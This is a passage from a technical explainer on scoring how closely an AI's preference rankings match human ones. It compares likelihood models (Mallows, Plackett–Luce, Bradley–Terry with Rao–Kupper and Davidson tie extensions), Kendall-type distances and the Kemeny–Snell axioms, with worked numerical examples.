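Here d is the Kendall distance from the central ranking, and q is the dispersion, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when human rankings are more spread out. If q is ½, each extra reversed pair halves a ranking's probability. The divisor ψ makes the probabilities add up to 1. For three items, ψ is (1 + q)(1 + q + q²), which equals 2.625 when q is ½.

| Human ranking | Kendall distance from ABC | Plackett–Luce, strengths 4, 2, 1 | Mallows, q = ½ |
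|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 0 | 0.381 | 0.381 |
| ACB | 1 | 0.190 | 0.190 |
| BAC | 1 | 0.229 | 0.190 |
| BCA | 2 | 0.057 | 0.095 |
| CAB | 2 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| CBA | 3 | 0.048 | 0.048 |

With these settings, the two models differ only when B comes first. Under Plackett–Luce, A is still four times as strong as C after B is placed, so the odds that A comes next are four to one. Under Mallows, the odds are two to one, because A and C are neighbours once B is removed and the odds between neighbours are always two to one.

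Likelihood depends on the AI's confidence as well as the order of its preferences. Suppose the human ranks the drafts BAC. The AI in the table gives this ranking a Plackett–Luce probability of 0.23. A second AI, with strengths of 100, 10 and 1, ranks the drafts in the same order as the first, so its Kendall distance from the human's ranking is also 1, but it gives that ranking a probability of only 0.09. An AI with no preferences would give it 1/6, or about 0.17. If the human had ranked the drafts ABC instead, the second AI would have given that ranking a probability of 0.82, compared with 0.38 for the first.

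To score many independent answers, we multiply their probabilities or, more conveniently, add the logarithms. This sum is the log-likelihood. We should compute it from held-out answers, which nobody used to train the AI or fit the probability model.

### Giving ties a probability

Under Bradley–Terry, somebody always wins, so a recorded tie between B and C has no probability. Two extensions from statistics fix this. In both, a number ν ("nu") controls how common ties are. For items i and j with strengths s, the Rao–Kupper model gives:

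P(i over j) = s_i / (s_i + ν s_j)

P(tie) = (ν² − 1) s_i s_j / ((s_i + ν s_j)(s_j + ν s_i))

The Davidson model gives:

P(i over j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j + 2ν√(s_i s_j))

P(tie) = 2ν√(s_i s_j) / (s_i + s_j + 2ν√(s_i s_j))

The table applies them to drafts A and B, with strengths of 4 and 2. Each value of ν makes two equally strong drafts tie half the time.

| Model | A chosen | Tie | B chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
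| Bradley–Terry | 0.67 | – | 0.33 |
| Rao–Kupper, ν = 3 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Davidson, ν = 1 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.17 |

Rao and Kupper assumed that judges declare a tie when the difference they perceive is below a threshold, so their model suits people who can't tell two drafts apart. Davidson designed his model to keep the odds of one draft winning rather than the other equal to the ratio of their strengths. Those odds are 2 to 1 in the Davidson and Bradley–Terry rows, but 2.8 to 1 in the Rao–Kupper row.

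*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses both models in direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference tuning normally based on Bradley–Terry. Developers usually discard training pairs without a clear winner. For the translation experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote 32 translations of each sentence, and the researchers ranked them by an automatic quality score. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For the experiment on summaries of online posts, the researchers used a first round of DPO to identify the tied pairs.

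Adding tied pairs to the training data for ordinary DPO made the translations and summaries worse. The Rao–Kupper and Davidson versions, trained with the same tied pairs, matched the quality of DPO trained only on clear pairs and stayed closer to the original model.

The researchers also tested whether the trained translation models could distinguish new clear pairs from new tied ones. They put each model's scores through the Rao–Kupper or Davidson formula and took the most probable verdict as the model's answer. The table shows the percentage of each kind of pair that the models identified correctly, at the training setting that gave the best overall accuracy.

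| Training | Clear pairs, Rao–Kupper rule | Tied pairs, Rao–Kupper rule | Clear pairs, Davidson rule | Tied pairs, Davidson rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 87.1 | 33.1 | 84.4 | 46.3 |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 72.0 | 62.1 | 59.1 | 82.8 |
| Tie-aware version matching the rule | 74.5 | 71.7 | 79.6 | 67.9 |

The model in the first row is the same under both rules, but Davidson's rule gives more ties. With these values of ν, a tie is the most probable verdict under Davidson's rule until one item is four times as strong as the other. Under the Rao–Kupper rule, the threshold is only 2.3 times.

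The model trained only on clear pairs gave most tied pairs a preference probability close to 0 or 1. An AI trained that way may therefore order the clear pairs well and still get a very low likelihood wherever people see little difference. The experiment is weaker evidence about human ties, because no person declared any of these pairs tied and the researchers set ν in advance instead of estimating it from people's answers.

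### When likelihood and distance agree

Taking the logarithm of the Mallows formula gives:

log P = d × log q − log ψ

Because the logarithm of q is negative and ψ depends only on q and the number of items, the log-likelihood falls linearly with distance when q is fixed. At q = ½, each reversed pair lowers the log-likelihood by 0.69. If several people rank the drafts, the AI with the smallest total distance from their rankings has the highest likelihood. Changing q affects how much the AI systems' likelihoods differ but not their order. For complete rankings without ties, this likelihood therefore gives no more information about which AI is closer than counting reversed pairs does.

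Lebanon and Mao describe one extension of the Mallows model to rankings with ties. It treats the order within a tied group as unknown and adds up the probabilities of all the full rankings that the tied ranking allows. If a human ranks A first, ties B and C, and ranks D last, the full ranking could be ABCD or ACBD. When the AI's order is BACD and q is ½, these are at distances 1 and 2, and their probabilities add up to 0.15. If the AI's order were ABCD, the total would be 0.30. The total depends on how many of the human's strict preferences the AI reverses, and not on how it orders B and C.

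That approach suits ties that reflect indecision. If ties are real judgments, we can replace Kendall distance with K(½), which counts a pair tied in only one of the two rankings as half a reversal. Escobedo and colleagues developed a way to sample tied and incomplete rankings from distributions related to the Mallows model. With K(½), however, the divisor ψ depends on how many ties the AI's ranking contains, so two AIs can be equally far from the human rankings but have different likelihoods. Suppose one person puts A ahead of B and another ties them. An AI that puts A ahead and an AI that ties them each have a total distance of half a reversal from the two people, but at q = ½ the likelihood is 0.15 for the first AI and 0.12 for the second.

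The link also changes when q varies between prompts. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives the example that people mostly agree on the answer to "1 + 1 = ?" but disagree more on an open question. *MallowsPO* (2024) therefore uses a training method that gives each prompt its own dispersion. If q is 0.1 for the sum and 0.9 for the open question, one reversed pair on the sum lowers a ranking's probability by a larger factor than 20 reversed pairs on the open question, whereas a plain total of reversed pairs weights every pair equally.

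### When they disagree

Suppose humans choose A over B 95% of the time and C over D 51% of the time. The majority ranks A above B and C above D. One AI reverses the first pair and another reverses the second, so over these two pairs both have a Kendall distance of 1 from the majority. Their expected agreement with a human answer is very different:

- If the AI reverses A and B, it is (0.05 + 0.51)/2 = 0.28.
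- If the AI reverses C and D, it is (0.95 + 0.49)/2 = 0.72.

An AI that follows the majority on both pairs scores 0.73, and the second AI is almost as good. The first makes a mistake that nearly everybody would notice.

Reducing the answers to a majority ranking before measuring the distance discards this information. Counting pairs doesn't discard it, since comparing each AI with every individual answer and then averaging also gives 0.28 and 0.72. A Mallows model centred on ABCD wouldn't restore the information, because A and B are neighbours in the ranking, as are C and D, so both pairs have the same chance of reversal. A Bradley–Terry model can represent the difference, because the gap in strength between A and B can be larger than the gap between C and D.

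Unlike average agreement, likelihood measures whether the AI's probabilities reflect how close each pair is. The next table uses log-loss, the average log-likelihood per answer with the sign reversed, so lower is better. Assigning 50% to each option in every pair gives a log-loss of 0.693.

| AI's probability for A over B | AI's probability for C over D | Pairs reversed | Expected agreement | Expected log-loss |
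|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 51% | 0 | 0.73 | 0.446 |
| 95% | 45% | 1 | 0.72 | 0.449 |
| 55% | 51% | 0 | 0.73 | 0.650 |
| 99% | 99% | 0 | 0.73 | 1.251 |
| 10% | 51% | 1 | 0.28 | 1.443 |

The AI in the second row puts C and D in the wrong order, but its score barely suffers because it rates them as nearly equal. The AI in the fourth row ranks everything in the right order but scores far worse than a coin flip, because it is nearly certain about a pair that people are split on.

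Even the AI in the first row, whose probabilities are exactly right, has a log-loss of 0.446. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove more generally that the Bradley–Terry log-loss equals a constant, which no model can change, plus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the human choice probabilities and the model's. This divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and the average weights each pair by how often it appears in the data. A log-loss is therefore hard to judge without knowing roughly how large the constant is. A value of 0.60 could be excellent if the choices are close but poor if they are obvious.

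### What the models assume

Bradley–Terry puts every item on one scale of strength. Five drafts form ten pairs, whose choice probabilities could in principle be unrelated, but the model describes all ten with only four free numbers. It also requires a strong form of transitivity. If people choose A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, this transitivity requires them to choose A over C at least 70% of the time, and Bradley–Terry predicts about 78%.

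People's preferences aren't always transitive. Suppose they choose draft A over B, B over C and C over A, each 70% of the time. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three drafts the same strength and predicts 50% for every pair, so someone who saw only the fitted strengths would wrongly conclude that people have no preferences here. As *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out, no single score per answer can fully capture such a cycle. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) drops the transitivity requirement, and its model predicted better on intransitive data, with examples from tennis and the video game StarCraft II.

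More data does not remove the errors caused by a model's false assumptions. Pukdee and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry models on artificial choices, some of which fitted the model's assumptions and some of which didn't. With about 131,000 comparisons, the average error in the predicted choice probabilities was 2.8 percentage points when the choices fitted the assumptions and 6.6 when they didn't. The learned scores had settled on nearly the same values in both cases. For real datasets, Pukdee and colleagues consider Bradley–Terry appropriate when the preferred and rejected answers to a prompt come from independent sources, and suspect when, for example, somebody made the preferred answer by editing the rejected one.

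Plackett–Luce also assumes that other items on the list don't affect the odds between two items. This is a probabilistic form of the independence condition discussed in an earlier section, which language models failed. The standard objection is the red bus–blue bus problem, in which a traveller is equally likely to go by car or by red bus, and then a blue bus is added that is identical except for its colour. The model gives each option a probability of one third, but the car should stay at one half and the two buses should split the rest. Near-copies are common among AI-written drafts, so a Plackett–Luce likelihood can underestimate how often people rank the one distinctive draft first.

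The likelihood calculation also assumes that answers are independent. If a person ranks A, B and C, the three resulting pairs depend on each other, because a ranking can't contain a cycle (such as A over B, B over C and C over A). Independent Bradley–Terry draws with strengths of 4, 2 and 1 would produce a cycle 18% of the time. Treating the pairs as independent makes the data look more informative than they are. If several people answer, using one strength per item blends their tastes, a problem covered in the section on human disagreement.

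Some apparent failures of Bradley–Terry come from using it to rank by average score, when it ranks by head-to-head wins. *AnyRank* (2026), which ranks policies (the decision rules that control an agent), gives a case where the method converges on the wrong order even with unlimited data. One policy scores 1 on 70% of attempts and 0 on the rest, for an average of 0.70. Another always scores 0.8 or 0.9 and averages 0.85. The first wins 70% of their head-to-head comparisons, so Bradley–Terry ranks it higher. That order is wrong for *AnyRank*, where the goal is the best average score, but it correctly shows which policy wins more often. Human choices often have no score behind them. Where there is one, such as a star rating, ranking by average rating and ranking by head-to-head wins can give different orders for the same reason.

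### Filling in missing comparisons

Probability models can use incomplete data that would leave a distance undefined. If people choose A over B at odds of two to one and B over C at the same odds, the Bradley–Terry model implies odds of four to one for A over C, even if nobody compared them. The comparisons only have to connect all the items. If raters compared A with B and C with D but never compared an item from one pair with an item from the other, the strengths estimated for the two pairs have no common scale.

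Fang and colleagues cite a classical result that the strengths that best fit a set of human answers are finite and unique only if, however we split the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten some item in the other. This is a stricter condition than having comparisons that connect all the items. The human in the running example put A ahead of every other draft, so the best-fitting strength for A is infinite. The same problem arises with anyone who gives one consistent ranking without ties. The usual remedy is to add a penalty or a prior assumption that keeps the strengths closer together, but the fitted probabilities then depend partly on how large this effect is. The problem doesn't arise if the strengths come from the AI and we use the human answers only to test them.

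Plackett–Luce can also handle the unread draft E. The odds between two items don't depend on the others, so we can delete E and calculate the likelihood from the remaining four. Suppose the strengths are 8, 4, 2 and 1 for B, A, C and D. If the person had an order for B and C but didn't report it, their ranking A | B, C | D has a probability of 0.17, against 0.08 for an AI with no preferences. Under Mallows, E can affect the score even though the person never read it. If q is ½, the chance that a person puts A ahead of B is 67% when the AI ranks A, B, E, but 76% when it ranks A, E, B, because A and B are then two places apart. Anyone using Mallows should therefore remove unread items from the AI's ranking first.

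When a person ranks only their favourites, the likelihood can be calculated by stopping after the last named item, as in Plackett–Luce, or by summing the probabilities of all the full rankings consistent with the list. In *Riffled Independence for Efficient Inference with Partial Rankings*, Huang, Kapoor and Guestrin (2012) use data from the 1980 election of the American Psychological Association, in which roughly a third of voters named only one of the five candidates. Their method assumes that each voter has a full ranking in mind and reveals part of it, and they state that it doesn't cover voters who haven't seen all the items.

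Another option is to break a list into pairs and fit Bradley–Terry as if the pairs were independent. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) reports that Lee, Yi and Oh found this ran faster and performed better than Plackett–Luce on the same lists, although Plackett–Luce has theoretical advantages.

The inferred chances are only as good as the assumptions behind them. If nobody had compared A with C in the earlier cycle, Bradley–Terry would predict that people choose A over C 84% of the time, when they actually choose C 70% of the time. The collected data would not reveal the error, because the model would fit the other two pairs perfectly.

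Near-certain answers cause a different problem, which *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) analyses. Under Bradley–Terry, if A and C each beat B 99% of the time, they are evenly matched. If A's true rate is 99.9%, A should beat C 91% of the time. Telling 99% from 99.9% takes thousands of answers, so when A and C both overwhelmingly beat a weak draft B, we learn very little about which of them is better. The paper proves that models of longer lists are less sensitive to such small differences than Bradley–Terry.

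Coverage also matters on real data. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four preference datasets and tested all four models on UltraFeedback, a set of general instructions and answers. Two safety-focused datasets gave accuracies of 74% and 75%. SHP gave 78% because its comparisons covered the test material better, even though the model trained on it learned smaller score gaps. Training on UltraFeedback's own training pairs gave the highest accuracy, 82%. Another reward model supplied the test labels, so these figures don't directly measure agreement with people.

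### Can Bradley–Terry training get the list wrong?

*Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments* (Zhao, Wang and Yin, 2025) argues that DPO cannot guarantee the correct order when a prompt has more than two answers, because it relies on Bradley–Terry. For one pair, a log-loss below 0.693 means that the preferred answer has the higher score. In the paper's counterexample with three answers, the correct order is 1, 2, 3, and the model scores them 0.7, 0.5 and 0.6 respectively. The average loss over the three pairs is 0.662, which is below the threshold, but the model ranks answer 3 above answer 2.

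The arithmetic is right, but it proves less than the paper suggests. An average loss below 0.693 doesn't guarantee that every pair is ordered correctly, but this is true of any average, including one over single pairs from different prompts. The arithmetic doesn't show that training leads to the wrong order. Swapping the last two scores lowers the loss to 0.629, so reducing the loss further favors correcting the mistake. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if human choices follow Bradley–Terry and the model is flexible enough, minimizing the loss recovers the human choice probabilities, and therefore the order, for the pairs that the data cover.

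Real training often stops short of that ideal, as the low ranking accuracies of tuned models in an earlier section showed. Zhao, Wang and Yin instead train on an approximation to a ranking measure from web search that gives more weight to the top places. With a model of 8 billion parameters, their method won 74.3% of comparisons against the starting model, judged by another AI model, while Bradley–Terry training on all pairs won 73.0%. This small gap is poor evidence that Bradley–Terry was a serious obstacle. The counterexample is more useful as a warning that a model can reverse some pairs and still have a good average log-likelihood, so the pair counts are worth reporting beside that average.

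### Choosing a measure

Calibration is a third way to compare an AI's preferences with human ones. We group pairs of drafts by the probability the AI gives to one draft being chosen, then check whether people choose that draft about that often. For example, among pairs where the AI gives one draft an 80% chance, people should choose that draft about 80% of the time. A later section covers calibration when the population is divided.

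| Measure | What it needs from the AI | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall distance | An order | The AI's confidence, and how one-sided the human preferences are |
| Held-out log-likelihood | A probability for every answer people can give, including ties | Whether a bad score comes from the wrong order or the wrong confidence |
| Calibration | Probabilities for enough pairs to form groups | Whether the AI can tell the drafts apart |

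Calibration alone is a poor measure of agreement because it is the easiest of the three to satisfy without knowing anything about people's preferences. If the drafts in each pair appear in random order, people choose the first one half the time, so an AI that always gives the first draft a 50% chance of being chosen is perfectly calibrated.

Log-likelihood measures both whether the AI's order is correct and whether its confidence is suitable, but it depends on the scale of the AI's scores. Doubling every score from a reward model squares the strengths, so 4, 2 and 1 become 16, 4 and 1. The order stays the same, but the chance of A over B rises from 67% to 80%. Two reward models could therefore differ in log-likelihood only because their scores are on different scales. A fair comparison fits one multiplier for each AI on a separate set of human answers before scoring the held-out ones. Log-likelihood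 is also sensitive to rater mistakes. If an AI gives an answer a probability of 1 in 10,000 and a rater clicks it by accident, that click lowers the log-likelihood about as much as 13 coin-flip guesses.

When the AI returns only a list, distance is the better choice. Using a likelihood would require someone to invent the dispersion or the strengths, and a Mallows likelihood would rank the AI systems in the same order as the distance, at least without ties. Distance also suits data from a single person who ranked each set of drafts once, as in the running example, because one answer per pair isn't enough to tell whether a preference is strong or nearly even.

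Held-out log-likelihood is worth the extra work when the AI gives meaningful probabilities and there are many human answers, preferably several per pair. It is particularly useful when most pairs are close, because distance then counts many reversals that people would hardly mind. If ties are common, the calculation needs the Rao–Kupper or Davidson model, with ν estimated from human answers. Calibration matters when someone acts on the AI's confidence, for example when an assistant sends its preferred draft if it is sure and asks the user if it isn't.

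## Properties a measure of agreement should have

Two measures can pick different winners from the same answers, as K(½) and strict preference overlap did for the assistant that ranked objects in a car. Because more data doesn't settle such a disagreement, another approach is to list the conditions, or axioms, that any acceptable measure must meet and see which measures meet them all. Kemeny did this in 1959, and in 1962 Kemeny and Snell published a proof that K(½), the distance behind tau-x, is the only distance that meets all the axioms.

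The result is less decisive than it sounds, because it depends mostly on one axiom that not everyone who tests a model will want.

### The Kemeny–Snell axioms

The axioms cover complete rankings, with or without ties. Mirkin and Fenner (2016), in *Tied rankings, ordered partitions, and weak orders*, state them in roughly this form, though they count the first two as one:

1. The distance is a metric. It is zero for identical rankings and positive for all others, it is the same in both directions, and it obeys the triangle inequality. Going from ABC to BAC and then to CBA can't be shorter than going straight to CBA.
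2. Distances add up if one ranking lies between two others (betweenness). A ranking lies between two others if, on every pair, it agrees with at least one of them or ties a pair that they order oppositely. For example, "A and B tied" lies between "A over B" and "B over A".
3. Renaming the items in both rankings changes nothing. ABC and BAC are as far apart as CBA and BCA.
4. If two rankings differ only within one block of neighbouring items, only that block counts. ABCD and BACD are as far apart as AB and BA.
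5. The smallest positive distance is 1.

With this unit, a pair tied in only one ranking adds 1 to the distance and a reversed pair adds 2, so the distance is twice K(½). Tau-x rescales this distance to run from 1 down to −1.

Mirkin and Fenner prove that it can be calculated simply, by listing every statement of the form "X is at least as good as Y" and counting those that one ranking accepts and the other rejects. In the running example, the person ties B and C, so they accept the statement in both directions. The model puts B ahead and accepts it in only one, which makes one difference. The person and the model put A and B in opposite orders, which makes two more. The total is 3, which is twice the K(½) of 1.5.

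### Betweenness does most of the work

A pair tied in only one of the two rankings counts as exactly half a reversal. Betweenness requires the step from "A over B" to "tied" and the step from "tied" to "B over A" to add up to a full reversal, and the two steps are equal because exchanging the names A and B turns one into the other.

Betweenness also forces errors at the top and bottom of a list to cost the same. Suppose a swap of first and second place costs x, and a swap of second and third costs y. There are two short routes from ABC to CBA:

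- through BAC and BCA, which costs x + y + x
- through ACB and CAB, which costs y + x + y

Every ranking on these routes lies between ABC and CBA, so both routes must equal the direct distance, and therefore x = y.

*A re-characterization of the Kemeny distance* (Can and Storcken, 2013) uses this argument to show that the fourth axiom is unnecessary because it follows from the others. The remaining four are all needed. Without the renaming axiom, we could give double weight to every pair that includes a particular item. Without the unit, any positive multiple of the distance would also satisfy the axioms. Without the metric conditions, the distance could be 1 for replacing an order with a tie and 2 for replacing a tie with an order.

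Without betweenness, many more distances satisfy the remaining axioms. Can and Storcken give the example of a distance that is 0 for identical rankings and 1 for all others, which is the exact-match score from the first section turned into a distance. It is a valid metric, although it treats one swapped pair the same as a complete reversal. K(1), the distance behind tie-aware accuracy, also meets every axiom except betweenness, so someone who prefers tie-aware accuracy to tau-x is rejecting only betweenness.

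It can be reasonable to reject that if falsely calling two drafts equally good deserves a full penalty, as discussed under scoring ties.

### Extending the axioms to rankings with gaps

A similar set of axioms covers rankings that leave items out. Here they are in terms of a coefficient that runs from −1 to 1:

| Axiom | In plain words | Small case |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Only items that both sides ranked count | Moving the unread draft E within the model's list changes nothing |
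| Symmetry | Exchanging the two rankings changes nothing | A \| B, C \| D and BACD score 0.50 whichever is the human's |
| Relaxed triangle inequality | The triangle inequality and betweenness hold on the items that all three rankings share | If all three rank A, B and C, a detour on those items is never a short cut |
| Anonymity | Renaming items in both rankings changes nothing | Calling the drafts 1 to 4 gives the same score |
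| Extension | If the rankings differ only within one block, only that block counts | For ABCD and BACD, only A and B matter |
| Scaling | The score is 1 only for identical rankings and −1 only for the exact reversal of a tie-free ranking | ABCD and DCBA score −1 |

The triangle inequality has to be relaxed because the ordinary version can fail when people leave some items unranked. Suppose one person ranks A over B, a second ranks only C and D, and a third ranks B over A. The second person shares no ranked items with the other two and so is at distance zero from both, but the distance between the first and third is greater than zero because they rank A and B in opposite orders. The relaxed version compares only items that all three people ranked, and here there are none.

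Top-k lists have a similar problem. Fagin and colleagues give an example with three two-item lists, relabelled here as drafts A, B; then A, C; then C, D. If we compare each pair of lists only on the items that appear in them, the first two lists are at distance 1, the last two are at distance 2, and the first and third are at distance 4 + 2p. This violates the triangle inequality for any penalty p, because 4 + 2p is more than 3. The violation arises because the set of items changes from one comparison to the next. If we know that there are exactly four drafts and tie the unlisted ones in last place, the three distances become 1 + 2p, 2 + 2p and 4 + 2p, and the triangle inequality holds whenever p is at least ½.

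Extension and scaling can't both be true as stated. ABCD and BACD differ only in the order of A and B, so extension scores them as if A and B were the only drafts, which gives −1. But scaling allows −1 only for a complete reversal, and tau-x gives 0.67. The extension axiom makes sense for the undivided distance, where swapping A and B adds the same amount however long the list is, but it fails once we divide by the number of pairs.

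The uniqueness result holds without the extension axiom. By Can and Storcken's argument, the only possible distances on any fixed set of shared items are multiples of K(½). Scaling so that a complete reversal has distance 1 gives K(½)/N, where N is the number of pairs of shared items. Scaled tau-x is 1 − 2K(½)/N, so it is the only coefficient that meets the remaining axioms.

Dividing each judge's distance by N, the number of pairs that judge compared, matters when judges compare different numbers of pairs. Suppose nine judges each compare one pair out of five drafts: three put A over B, two put B over C, two put C over D and two put D over E. A tenth judge ranks all five drafts level. A model that returns ABCDE agrees perfectly with the first nine judges, but its total K(½) is 5, all of it from the tenth judge's ten ties. A model that ties everything has a lower total, 4.5, and so appears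 to agree better. After dividing by N, the totals are 0.5 for ABCDE and 4.5 for the model that ties everything. This is the argument against pooling pairs mentioned in an earlier section, and it is persuasive if each judge should count equally, although a judge who compared one pair tells us much less about the model than a judge who compared ten.

### Free ties and the triangle inequality

The three possible rankings of two drafts, "A over B", "tied" and "B over A", are enough to show which tie penalties p make K(p) a metric. Under K(p), the first and last are at distance 1, and "tied" is at distance p from each. The distances through "tied" add up to 2p, so the triangle inequality requires 2p to be at least 1. If p is 0.3, they add up to only 0.6, which is less than the direct distance of 1.

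K(p) violates the triangle inequality only mildly when the penalty p is between 0 and ½. Fagin and colleagues call a distance a "near metric" if a detour can be shorter than the direct route by at most a fixed factor. For complete rankings with ties, K(p) is a near metric with a factor of 1/(2p), so at p = 0.25 a detour is always at least half as long as the direct route.

When p = 0, breaking a tie adds nothing to the distance, whichever draft ends up ahead. "A over B" is then at distance zero from "tied", and "tied" is at distance zero from "B over A". By the triangle inequality, the measure can't be a metric unless "A over B" is also at distance zero from "B over A". The same problem arises with longer lists, because the ranking that ties everything is at distance zero from every order. A measure that satisfied the triangle inequality would therefore give every model a perfect score.

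Free tie-breaking is still a sensible rule for many human rankings. Brandenburg and colleagues describe voters who accept, without penalty, any order that doesn't contradict their preferences. A person who couldn't decide between B and C would likewise accept either order. However, a measure that uses this rule is not a metric.

The distance 1 − tau-b also violates the triangle inequality. Suppose one person ranks A and B as tied above C, and another ranks A above a tie between B and C. The distance between their rankings is 0.50, but each is only about 0.18 from the ranking A, B, C without ties, and those two distances add up to about 0.37.

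### Whether one comparison needs a metric

A measure does not need to satisfy the triangle inequality to show which of two models is closer to one person's ranking. Squared Kendall distance, for example, violates the inequality. The squared distance is 1 from ABC to BAC and 1 from BAC to BCA, but 4 from ABC to BCA, because those two rankings are two swaps apart. It still orders the two models the same way as the unsquared distance.

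*Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (Rowland, Omidshafiei et al., 2019) uses a Kendall metric to measure errors in ranking AI agents that play football and poker. The errors shrank as the researchers sampled more games. To observe this, they needed a measure that falls to zero at the correct ranking, but it didn't have to satisfy the triangle inequality.

The inequality lets us reason from one comparison to another. Suppose a person ranks the drafts again a week later and the new ranking is at Kendall distance 1 from the old one. A model at distance 3 from the old ranking must then be at a distance between 2 and 4 from the new one. Without the inequality, we could not bound the change in the model's score, even knowing that the person barely changed their mind.

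Symmetry is also questionable when the human is the standard, though it is right for comparing two people, since neither is the reference. Missing one of the person's preferences may matter more than ranking one item above another when the person tied them. Strict preference overlap, which separates these errors, is asymmetric. In the running example, it is 0.80 because the model reproduces four of the person's five preferences. If the model's list were the standard, it would be 0.67, because the person would reproduce four of the model's six.

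If we drop symmetry, we can ignore the human ties that a model splits and still satisfy the triangle inequality. The distance is then D + Tm, the number of the person's strict preferences that the model fails to reproduce. Going from the person's "A over B" to "tied" adds 1, and going from "tied" to "B over A" adds 0. The total is 1, the same as for the direct reversal, so the inequality holds as long as we always measure from the standard to the ranking being tested. The proof about free ties relied on the distance being the same in both directions.

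### Demands that the axioms leave out

The axioms don't require **a known chance level**, and tau-x's chance level depends on how many pairs each side ties. Gazeel tried to fix this by replacing the betweenness axiom with a requirement that randomly drawn rankings score zero on average. No single tie penalty meets that requirement for every list length. Gazeel listed all rankings of two to seven items and found that the right penalty seemed to approach ½, the penalty tau-x uses, as lists got longer.

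An exact formula shows why. If each side ties a share t of the pairs, the penalty that gives an average of zero is

p = (2 − t) / (4(1 − t))

For randomly drawn rankings, the share of tied pairs, t, is 1/3 with two items, 3/13 with three and 13/75 with four, so the penalties are 0.625, 0.575 and 0.552. As the lists get longer, t shrinks towards zero and the penalty approaches ½. But t stays high with coarse ratings. If both sides tie half the pairs, the penalty would have to be 0.75, so Gazeel's derivation of tau-x is weak support for using it on such ratings.

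The Kemeny–Snell axioms contradict the requirement of **no reward for tying everything**. Suppose a person strictly orders S pairs and ties T pairs. A model that ties everything has a K(½) of S/2. A model that returns a random tie-free list reverses half of the strict preferences on average and splits all the ties, so its average K(½) is S/2 + T/2. Tying everything therefore beats guessing if the person ties even one pair. This seems fair, since a model with no information about the person's preferences should probably return ties, but tying everything can also beat a correct and detailed answer.

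Mirkin and Fenner found a clear case of this. Suppose four people each divide five drafts into a better group and a worse group, giving the rankings A | B, C, D, E; A, B | C, D, E; A, B, C | D, E; and A, B, C, D | E. The order ABCDE reproduces every preference that any of them expressed, yet its total K(½) is 10, compared with 7 for the two-level ranking A, B | C, D, E. Mirkin and Fenner conclude that the Kemeny rule is rather insensitive to the data and needs a more sensitive method alongside it. For scoring a model, strict preference overlap could serve as that second method, because it gives ABCDE a perfect score.

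**Sensitivity to stakes** also conflicts with the axioms. Farnoud (2013) uses click rates on search results to argue that errors at the top should count for more, and proposes removing one of Kemeny's axioms to allow this. Betweenness has to be the one removed. Removing the block axiom alone wouldn't be enough, because the others imply it. Suppose a swap of first and second place has length 1, a swap of second and third has length ½, and the distance between two rankings is the length of the shortest route. From ABC to CBA, the route through ACB and CAB has length 2, and the route through BAC and BCA has length 2.5. This distance is still a metric, but BAC is no longer on a shortest route even though it lies between the two rankings.

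Weights on items, such as those Kumar and Vassilvitskii give highly relevant documents, conflict with the renaming axiom. If one draft promises a refund the company can't pay, ranking it first is worse than most other mistakes, and we would want the measure to depend on which draft it is. Renaming the items doesn't change the result if each item keeps its weight.

**Stability** means that a small change in the answers should cause only a small change in the score. Suppose the person ranks A first and ties B, C and D behind it, while the model ranks B first and ties A, C and D. Both order only one pair, A and B, and they disagree on it, so gamma is −1. If the model then moves A just ahead of C and D, gamma jumps to 0.33, while tau-b rises from −0.33 to 0.26 and tau-x from 0 to 0.33.

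Measures that divide by the number of compared pairs, N, are stable only if N is large enough. Reversing the model's answer on one pair that the person strictly ordered moves tau-x by 2/N, which is 0.33 with six pairs and 0.04 with 45. The scaling axiom requires the full range from −1 to 1 even with one shared pair, so a score based on few pairs will always be unstable.

**Ease of explanation** favours the simple proportions. A reader needs no statistics to understand "the model gave the person's verdict on four of six pairs" or "the model reproduced four of the person's five preferences". Explaining tau-x takes a sentence about half-penalties, and tau-b is hard to put in words because it includes a square root. Speed of calculation rarely matters. Bansal and Fernández-Baca's method counts the reversed and tied pairs for two long lists without checking every pair, and its running time grows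 only slightly faster than the number of items.

### How the measures compare

In the next table, h is the share of pairs that the human ties and m is the share that the model ties. A measure "gives a metric" if subtracting it from its maximum produces a metric. The last two columns show the average score for unrelated rankings and the score of a model that ties every pair.

| Measure | Gives a metric | Symmetric | Always defined | Unrelated rankings | Everything tied |
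|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma | No | Yes | No | 0 | Undefined |
| Tau-a | No | Yes | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Tau-b | No | Yes | No | 0 | Undefined |
| Tau-x | Yes | Yes | Yes | hm | h |
| Tie-aware accuracy | Yes | Yes | Yes | hm + (1 − h)(1 − m)/2 | h |
| Strict preference overlap | No | No | Unless the human ties everything | (1 − m)/2 | 0 |
| Vigna's weighted tau | No | Yes | No | 0 | Undefined |

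Only the last measure gives extra weight to the top places. The two that give a metric are also the only two that reward tying everything. A metric must put two identical rankings at distance zero, even if they contain ties, so shared ties have to count as agreement. A model can therefore gain agreement by tying items, even if it has no information about the person's preferences. Tau-a doesn't count shared ties as agreement, so a ranking with ties can't get the maximum score even against itself.

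Chance levels also explain some of the spread in the running example, where h is 1/6 and m is 0. Tau-x, tie-aware accuracy and overlap are 0.50, 0.67 and 0.80, but their chance levels are 0, 0.42 and 0.50. If we rescale each measure so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1, they become 0.50, 0.43 and 0.60. Accuracy is then lower than tau-x, and overlap's lead over tau-x shrinks from 0.30 to 0.10.

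### Choosing by purpose

No measure in the table meets every demand, so the choice should start from what the score is for:

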